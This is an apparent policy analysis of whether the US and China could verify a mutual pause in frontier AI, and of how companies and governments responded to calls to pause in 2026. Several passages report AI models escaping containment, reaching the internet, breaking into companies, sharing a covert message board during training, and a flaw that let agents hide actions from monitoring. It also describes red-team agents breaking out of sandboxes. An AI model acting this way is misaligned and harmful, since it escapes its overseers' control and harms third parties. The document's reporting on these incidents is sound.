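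An AI project differs from the Soviet programme most in the supplies it needs. That programme used common laboratory equipment and left few signs that a satellite could distinguish from ordinary industry. A frontier training run needs a lot of electricity and a very large number of specialised chips from a few manufacturers.

### What could reveal an AI project

Power use is probably the hardest sign of a restart to hide. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and only about 500 data centres in the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a range of 335 to 1,325. Inspectors could visit every site within a year or two, even if the highest estimate is right.

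Satellites can find many of these sites from their cooling equipment, and infrared images can add evidence that a building is giving off heat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of two data centres, in Ajman and Memphis, with what their owners had announced, and found inconsistencies. But images do not show who is using a data centre or for what. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying its searches can miss sites below 100 megawatts, even in the United States. Satellite images would be much more useful under an agreement that made each country declare its data centres, because any large site missing from the list would need an explanation.

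Chip purchases leave records, but smuggling into China shows that many chips can still go missing. Epoch AI found evidence in indictments and press investigations that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the total is 660,000, which would mean that less than half left a public trace. American investigators had little access inside China. An agreement would give them more, but a government that meant to cheat would still try to keep them away from the chips it was using to do so.

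Inspections have the best record of detecting violations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviewed nuclear treaties and found no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each type, though only a few states had attempted serious violations. Weaker early systems missed some violations. One of them focused on the nuclear sites that countries had declared, and any AI agreement that monitored only declared data centres would have the same weakness.

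Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left, according to Uppsala University (2026). Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. For AI, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests cameras in data centres, records from the companies that supply them, and visits to suspicious sites. Inspectors would also check building plans for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants.

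War on the Rocks points out that the openness a state needs to prove it is complying may also expose its secrets, which helps explain why arms control is rare. An inspector in an AI data centre might learn about military work or see a company's most valuable model.

Much of the equipment for less intrusive checks does not exist yet. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that, with a serious effort, countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. A pause that began sooner would need cruder methods. As a last resort, according to *The Closing Window*, states could switch their chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm they had no power. That would be simple to check, but both countries would lose the income from running their existing models.

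Checks on declared chips cannot find undeclared ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways to verify limits on research, sorted into four groups, one of which is for uncovering secret projects. The people working on a secret project may provide some of the earliest signs of it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

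An intelligence agency could look for the same pattern in AI. It could list the few thousand people in China who have trained large models and note who stopped publishing, stopped speaking at conferences or changed jobs. If several hundred went quiet within a few weeks, that would be hard to explain. The sign would be weaker if the researchers stayed at their usual workplaces, or if they worked for one of the many companies that already publish little of their frontier work. This method would also miss research done by AI agents. But the mobilisation argument is about people, and a secret surge of tens of thousands would be harder to hide than a project of a few hundred because it would disrupt far more careers.

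### How many chips could stay hidden

*How to Catch a GPU* gives the most detailed public estimate of what physical searches can find. It concludes that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody tries to hide them. Below that size, the smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building. If a state tries to hide its data centres, inspectors cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be difficult to conceal. The 10-megawatt limit comes from one piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

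Inspectors cannot rule out hidden sites in the size range that matters most. A hidden site with 100,000 chips could finish a run on the scale of Astra's within months. One with 10,000 chips would take at least ten times as long, or roughly three to five years, which gives the other side a long time to find it.

Sales records can help set an upper limit on the number of hidden chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that investigators could trace most of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for worldwide. The largest hidden cluster could have no more chips than that, and would almost certainly have far fewer, because the untraced chips have many different owners.

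The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. Its Plan A is a proposed deal in which the United States and China would license chip sales and audit each other's factories. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in very large data centres and the rest can be traced through customer records. If the other 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips escaped, about 300,000 would be missing. That would still be enough for a run like Astra's if one government controlled them all and put them together. But 300,000 H100s would draw about 390 megawatts, far above the level at which satellites can find a site. Splitting them among smaller sites would make them harder to see but less efficient.

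### What chance of detection is enough

A government may decide not to cheat even if it would probably get away with it. In Gan's example, each country values a mutual pause at 2.5, a successful breakout at 3.2 and a race at 1.0. If a country cheats and is discovered in time, the result is a race. If the chance of discovery in time is q, cheating is worth 1.0q + 3.2(1 − q), which equals the value of the pause when q is about 32%. At the start of the pause, when the follower needs 12 months to catch up, a monitoring system that takes an average of 31 months to find a violation would be just good enough to remove the incentive to cheat.

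Few governments would be comfortable with a system that let a cheating rival succeed 68% of the time. To reduce the rival's chance of success to 5%, the system would need to find violations in four months on average, which would require almost eight times as much monitoring. In the example, neither country would accept that much. With the most monitoring both would accept, the chance of catching a cheat within a year is about 49%.

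As the window shrinks, deterrence costs more, and after 18.9 months the pause is no longer worth the cost of policing it. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. If a country needs two months to restart its programme, the agreement is worth its cost for only 10.9 months. Gan says he had no evidence to guide some of the values he gives the outcomes, so these figures don't predict how long a real agreement would last. They do suggest that money spent on staying ready to restart could be as useful as money spent on inspectors.

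The threat to restart must also be believable. In the scenario behind the model, a race that starts at once has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A government that believed this might stay paused even after discovering that its rival had cheated, because joining the race would make things worse. The rival would then have little reason to fear being caught. In the model, the threat becomes believable after about six months, once safety research has made a race less dangerous. Until then, an agreement would need some other penalty, such as trade sanctions, which Gan does not model.

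### Spreading, disguising and shrinking the work

Sceptics of verification argue that a cheat could divide its training among many small sites, each too small to attract attention. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) simulated this method and found a gap in the group's own draft agreement. MIRI then tightened the rule on which groups of chips an owner must register. It calculates that the change nearly doubles the cost of cheating this way and forces the cheat to use five times as many sites.

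A frontier-scale run would then need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit all of them. MIRI thinks nobody could guarantee that so many people would stay silent, and that a surprise inspection of one site might lead inspectors to the rest. The Soviet biological programme kept its secret with a comparable number of staff, but they worked inside guarded institutes. People travelling between thousands of scattered buildings would be much harder to control. The simulation extends published results to scales that nobody has tried, so the true cost could be higher or lower.

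Disguising training as inference may be a more serious problem, because the cheat could use declared chips in a large, efficient data centre and would have the fast breakout time in the earlier example. The designers of the hardwired pause reply, in Mint, that such a deception would be hard to keep up at the scale required. That answer is better for pretraining than for post-training, because much of post-training is inference.

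Inspectors could measure each data centre's power use and network traffic, or rerun samples of its declared work to see whether the results match. If 5% of the declared jobs were false and inspectors reran 100 chosen at random, the chance of missing every false one would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Rerunning jobs works only if the records cover everything the chips did and inspectors can reproduce each job exactly. Researchers are still developing such methods.

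The hardest problem is that training needs less compute each year. By one estimate, the number of chips needed for pretraining falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would need only 10,000 in about two years, few enough for a site near the limit of what satellites can find. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that the search for hidden chips will fail before any other part of an agreement, because supervising known chips and tracking new ones depend less on the size of the site.

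The ban on efficiency research in MIRI's draft agreement would slow this trend if inspectors could enforce it. Old chips will also break down over time, and a cheat could not easily replace them if factories were under inspection. Gan suggests setting stricter deadlines for detection as the pause goes on, or restarting development earlier. A pause of a year or two would therefore be much easier to inspect than one of ten years, provided the two governments had the inspection system working before the pause began.

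## How AI companies have responded to calls to pause

No leading AI company paused when campaigners first asked them to in 2023. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some training for weeks without waiting for a rival to do the same. Most of these halts followed incidents in which the companies' models got out of the environments meant to contain them. Smaller research projects continued, and both companies kept selling products.

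### What the open letters asked for

The Future of Life Institute published its letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called for a verifiable pause of at least six months that included "all key actors", which meant a mutual pause rather than one by America alone. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange the pause quickly.

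None of the main laboratories stopped. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticised the letter and made no commitment to pause. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a new AI company in July.

In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely. The ban had no fixed length, and the statement did not define which training runs would count as developing superintelligence, so a company could not tell from it which run to cancel.

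Employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, two months before Amodei used the phrase. It asked for less than the campaigners had. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, it called for preparations to slow down if necessary, and people then argued about when slowing down would be prudent and whether to prepare at all. During that debate, it emerged that OpenAI's models had shared an unofficial message board for months during training, which OpenAI noticed only after the attack on Hugging Face, and many people became more alarmed.

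### Anthropic's conditional promises

In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It removed that promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, according to Semafor, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the race argument, willingness to pause also depends on the size of the lead.

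In June Anthropic said a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but only if several companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, stopped together under rules that everyone could check. It said that if one company stopped alone, rivals would race ahead. The New Indian Express reports that Anthropic thought such a deal would be harder to police than nuclear arms control, because training is easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic planned to convene officials, scientists and competitors to work out how a pause could operate.

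techtrenches.dev, a newsletter critical of the company, calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival will always refuse. That may turn out to be right. But in a stag hunt, where each side wants to stop only if the other does, a conditional promise still helps if others believe it. For Anthropic's promise to have this effect, somebody would need to find out whether the other companies would make the same one.

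### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

The table includes halts to training and testing as well as release delays. The last column gives what outsiders could confirm for themselves.

| Date | Company | What stopped | How long | Stated reason | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About four months | Its hacking abilities | Customers could see it was not on sale |
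| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Some post-training of models meant for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face attack; Astra's hacking abilities | No published outside check |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned post-training run | Still on hold on 18 August | More tests of behaviour and safeguards | No published outside check |
| August | Anthropic | External cyber tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Better security and alignment | Outside testers could confirm the halted tests |
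| September | OpenAI | Post-training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | A model reached the internet | No published outside check of the dates |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date given | Unauthorised behaviour | Customers could see it was not on sale |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Theft of weights; alignment | Anthropic alone |

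Immediately after the July attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers for any job that could execute code. It also stopped reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, tests and work on customer products continued.

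Besides the attack, another reason for the hold was early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking abilities in the company's safety policy, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the company had begun to rewrite that policy. OpenAI said the stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

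OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before restarting training.

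OpenAI described this work in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, more than three weeks after training had resumed. The day before, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found in a trial review earlier that year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

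OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but continued to develop better models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns about Astra. By late November, the company had published measurements for GPT-6.2 and for a further internal model that scored better still.

### Whether Anthropic's November delay is real

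Anthropic's pretraining delay is the best candidate for a pause made out of caution, because Amodei says no incident caused it. He announced it on 30 November in the essay that set out his five principles for a law. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to protect its weights from theft and improve alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

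UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller experiments continued, and Amodei accepts that they will make up for some of the lost time.

The objection from techtrenches.dev is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining start. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough. A company whose chips or data had arrived late could describe the delay as caution, and outsiders could not tell the difference.

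The best evidence that a delay took place is in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic told investors there that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to guard against theft of its weights. Even this critic believes that some delay took place, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic made the decision at least five weeks before the essay, so it did not invent the delay for the essay. But readers cannot check the dates from the prospectus, which mentions the delay among the risks to the business, while the essay presents it as an example for other companies.

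Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. The rise is poor evidence of whether investors thought the delay would cost little, because MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them.

An outsider with enough access could settle the matter by comparing Anthropic's original schedule with its records of chip use. METR's researchers worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, so they left before pretraining was due to start. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its report. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but thezvi says neither has fully kept that promise, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets.

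Even a real delay may not slow Anthropic much. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). If Anthropic lost six weeks of progress every year, its models would still improve about 1.8 times as fast as a year earlier (2 × 46/52).

The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model for capability research would also do little to slow development. In the earlier example of ten models, it would extend the total from 12 months to about 16, compared with 39 for 90-day waits. Safety and security research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge this, but techtrenches.dev points out that the essay does not mention anyone checking what the new model does during those two weeks.

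### OpenAI's proposed limits

In November OpenAI proposed limits based on what models can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures that companies usually keep secret and suggested using them to decide when developers should stop. Sam Altman endorsed the proposal.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability p to each correct fragment (or "token") of a test text N tokens long, then

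log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(p) over all N tokens.

Lower scores are better. A perfect model would give every correct token a probability of 1 and score zero. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.99, or 37%. The table adds these probabilities to the scores in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, assuming the scores use natural logarithms, as developers normally do.

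| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Not yet known |

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" in the last range but does not know what they will be. He also thinks AI could find a series of fundamental improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring could improve. Developers would agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

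The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of where new abilities may appear, and Pachocki did not propose it as the limit. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

Comparing companies would also be difficult. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If one model splits a passage into 1,000 tokens and scores 0.76, another that splits it into 1,300 tokens and predicts the whole passage equally well would score 0.58 and seem far more advanced. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but companies would still need a shared test text that none of their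 models had seen. OpenAI used a private sample of its own code, and according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, other laboratories have not released comparable figures.

A perplexity limit would also miss most of what happens in post-training, which may now use more than half of the leading companies' compute. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's own chart, although they were released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made between the two releases. Pachocki says the limits should use other measurements too, but doesn't specify them.

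As training methods improve, a company can build a better model within the same compute cap, whereas the proposed limit on the model's perplexity would still apply. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. However, inspectors can count chips without seeing a model, but would need access to it to measure its perplexity. The limit would therefore suit companies that cooperate and do little to expose a secret project.

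On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence could exceed people. According to UA.News, there would be a series of levels, and a company would have to show it could manage each level's risks before moving to it. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other companies to promise the same. But its statement contained no numerical limit, and Altman and Brockman, unlike Amodei, did not explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

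### What other developers did

Google announced Gemini 4 on 30 September, while OpenAI's training was still paused, but initially restricted access to the model. On 18 September, Google had disclosed an incident of its own, in which Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May. KTVU reports that Google disclosed it only after The Wall Street Journal asked.

In August, a Meta model also broke into another company. On 15 September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that AI companies did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had independently delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Both companies could argue that they handle their own risks without a common policy, but neither seems to have announced a training pause like OpenAI's.

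No Chinese laboratory appears to have announced a pause either. The public objections from China came mostly from individual engineers and government advisers. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 may be delayed about as long as Anthropic's model, but the cause is a shortage of compute.

### What short pauses reveal about the race

OpenAI paused training in August and again in September, which shows that a company does not always have to keep training because its rivals do. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if OpenAI had made no progress in that time and every other American company had stopped too, a national lead of 6.5 months would have shrunk only to about 5.7 months. The American lead seemed to be growing by late November, though estimates based on released models cannot yet reflect Anthropic's delay.

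The pauses were too short and too limited to test the mobilisation argument. OpenAI announced the August pause two weeks after it began, and the September pause lasted 11 days. Chinese officials would have had little time to exploit either one. China did not respond with a surge of researchers, but this is weak evidence of what it would do during an announced year-long pause.

OpenAI had good reason to stop whether or not Google did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. If it had continued without fixing the faults, its models might have attacked someone else, and it could have lost customers or faced lawsuits. A company has much less reason to stop alone when everyone shares the danger and its rivals would go on creating it.

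Anthropic's delay goes somewhat further, since by Amodei's account no incident caused it, and it partly concerned alignment. But protecting model weights also helps a company stay ahead, so spending six weeks on security could preserve more of its lead than it loses through the delay. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and had earlier worked at OpenAI, still accuses both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself.

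## How governments have responded to calls to pause

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has paused frontier AI development or offered the other a pause. President Trump rejected a slowdown mainly because he wants to keep the American lead, and Chinese officials have treated American calls for one as an attempt to hold China back. In 2026 the two governments agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the American account, they also agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions. Their agreements do not limit how capable a model either country may train.

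### The June order and the Fable letter

Trump first planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May 2026. He called off the signing after technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the ceremony (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order*). He said he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, relays reports that David Sacks and other industry figures had telephoned him beforehand.

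Under the narrower order that Trump signed on 2 June, companies can choose to give the government up to 30 days to examine certain frontier models before release, but they do not need a licence. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), describes this as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. The National Security Agency runs the benchmarks, which are classified.

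Ten days later the government took a much more forceful step. On Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government issued a directive barring all foreign nationals from using it or another new model, Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying, although CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown.

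The directive was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a company privately that a particular export needs a licence. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* reports that the apparent trigger was a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, about ways to get round the model's safeguards. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said on the podcast that the directive showed the voluntary system was in effect mandatory. He supported regulation but complained that the government had no clear framework. He said that Canadians could not use an American model, while loopholes let the chips used to make such models go to China.

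The Fable case shows that a state can halt the use of a model within hours if one company runs it on its own servers. The government needed no new law. Stopping a training run might be harder, because a company that trains a model at home with American staff exports nothing and could challenge the order in court. But frontier laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so a letter barring them from working on a model in training could slow the work considerably.

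If the Commerce Department ordered a pause by letter, it could lift the order in a day, whereas companies would have to wait for Congress to repeal a pause written into law. A pause ordered by letter would therefore let the United States respond more quickly to a Chinese surge, but China might trust it less because it would be so easy to withdraw.

Beijing could probably stop its own companies just as fast, given how abruptly its regulators halted Ant Group's listing. Withdrawing a released model would be harder, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Enforcement at home is therefore a smaller obstacle to a mutual pause than proving compliance to the other side. Anyone with an account could see that Fable was no longer available, but a foreign government could not tell from that whether Anthropic was still training its successor.

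### Trump's reasons for refusing a slowdown

Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on 13 September, the day after the essay appeared. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted "to keep it that way", according to TechRadar. He also blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI. *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Trump thought guardrails could be added.

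He gave another reason that month in a telephone call to Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes him as saying that AI would not take over the world and that "The whole thing is a hoax." This objection is broader than the one about China, because a treaty with good inspections could address fears that China would catch up but would not give someone who thinks the danger is imaginary a reason to sign.

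On 24 September, the day of his Washington summit with Xi Jinping, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). However, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards on AI that day, while Trump resisted them.

Five days later, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after his preferred term for AI. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and a company could adopt all of these measures without slowing the training of its next model.

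Trump's tone changed in November, after his party lost the midterm elections. He told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he did not "mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them, but would not accept rules that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to bdnews24's *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). On 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he again warned against regulation that would "stifle" the industry, Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports.

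The next day Trump announced in Washington that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had previously called the danger a hoax, but KJZZ reports that he was now under pressure over a series of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. He did not say what the guardrails would be. They could be rules on testing or military use, which companies could follow without slowing down.

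### Proposals in Congress

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill against building more AI computing power would let existing data centres go on training models, so it would be closer to pacing than to a pause. Companies could try to build abroad, but Trump said in November that he would not allow that. If both policies took effect, American companies' compute would almost stop growing while China's continued to rise. The bill is therefore more open than a mutual pause to the objection that it would help China in the AI race.

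Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. She added that this could not wait until 2027. She made the call in a social media post sharing a 22 November essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. She did not explain in the post how a pause would work or whether China would have to join.

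The Democrats' success in the midterms improves the prospects for some regulation when the new Congress meets in January. A pause is much less likely, because Trump could veto it and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

### What Beijing has said

China's Foreign Ministry has not formally rejected a pause. Asked about the American executives on 14 September, its spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said all parties should promote "open and inclusive" AI development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Forbes BiH's *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja*, a Bosnian translation of a Forbes article, notes that he did not comment directly on the proposal to slow down.

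Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof" that the United States wanted technological hegemony, although Amodei does not speak for the US government. Forbes BiH quotes the Global Times as saying that his plan would first choke China's development and then offer it conditional talks about slowing. This description is hostile, but Amodei does put chip controls before any agreement with Beijing.

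The state newspaper also asked three Chinese researchers for their views. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow it down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Because a state newspaper chose all three, their views are a poor guide to what Chinese scientists generally think. Other Chinese researchers have supported limits. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 open letter, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence.

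Chinese officials do see dangers in AI. In an essay published on the same day as Amodei's, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that American models could find software flaws on a large scale and threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Amodei fears the same abilities, but Chen was worried that American models have them. A minister with that worry would probably want China to build equally strong models for its own defence.

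Xi has repeatedly said that AI must remain "under human control". He said so at the White House in September and, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff (2026), again in Shenzhen. Supporters of a pause could quote the phrase, since developers might have to stop to keep control. But Xi has not said at what level of capability development should stop, and a government can keep training models while insisting they are under control.

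### Why Beijing has not proposed a pause

The writer Richard Hanania finds China's position odd because its government readily uses force to suppress anything it considers harmful, including video games. One explanation is that Beijing treats control at home separately from competition abroad. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, says that China strictly regulates public content and the security of AI systems but supports faster development because it wants higher industrial productivity. Trump's claim on *60 Minutes* that "China has no guardrails" is therefore wrong about what chatbots may say and how companies must secure them, but closer to the truth about training, because no known Chinese rule limits how capable a model may be.

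Suspicion of American motives is another explanation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Korea Times that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation would look like if the United States wants help with safety while denying China chips. A pause would also require China to agree to stop while it was behind.

A pause would also undercut China's diplomacy. Xi has called for a framework for governing AI among developing countries and presents China as a leader in open models. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as using those models to court the rest of the world. The models would become less attractive if China stopped improving them, though under a mutual pause American models would stop improving too.

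Beijing may also see no need to hurry. After the Shenzhen summit, Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, said Xi's aim had been "to keep dragging things out and keep talking", as quoted in bdnews24's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). He was talking about relations with Washington in general, including trade.

If Beijing mainly objects to containment, an American offer to relax chip controls in return for a mutual pause should interest it. If it mainly wants economic growth, the offer would make little difference, and China would keep refusing even after it had caught up. Washington has not publicly made such an offer, and the public statements fit both explanations, so nobody outside the two governments can tell which is closer to the truth. None of the explanations for China's refusal requires it to be planning a surge.

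### What the two governments have agreed

Talks between the United States and China began at a summit in Beijing in May, where the two countries agreed to a new round of discussions on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) notes that they signed nothing. Announcements since then have gone further, though half of them rely on later statements by American officials.

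| Agreement | Announced | Evidence | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | 25 September | White House fact sheet | Whether it could lead to any limits |
| Channel for reporting AI incidents | 25 September | White House fact sheet | What counts as an incident |
| People involved in major military decisions | 20 November | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, on television | Which operations count, and how to check |
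| "Joint guardrails" | 20 November | Trump, to reporters | What they are and when they would start |

Bessent had worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials before the September summit. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. During a pause, a government could use such a channel to ask about suspicious activity before restarting its own training, but it would depend on the other government telling the truth.

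The White House has tried to keep its superintelligence dialogue with China narrow. Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy, wrote that talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). A mutual pause with inspections would be global governance by almost any definition, so his objection would apply even if China offered one.

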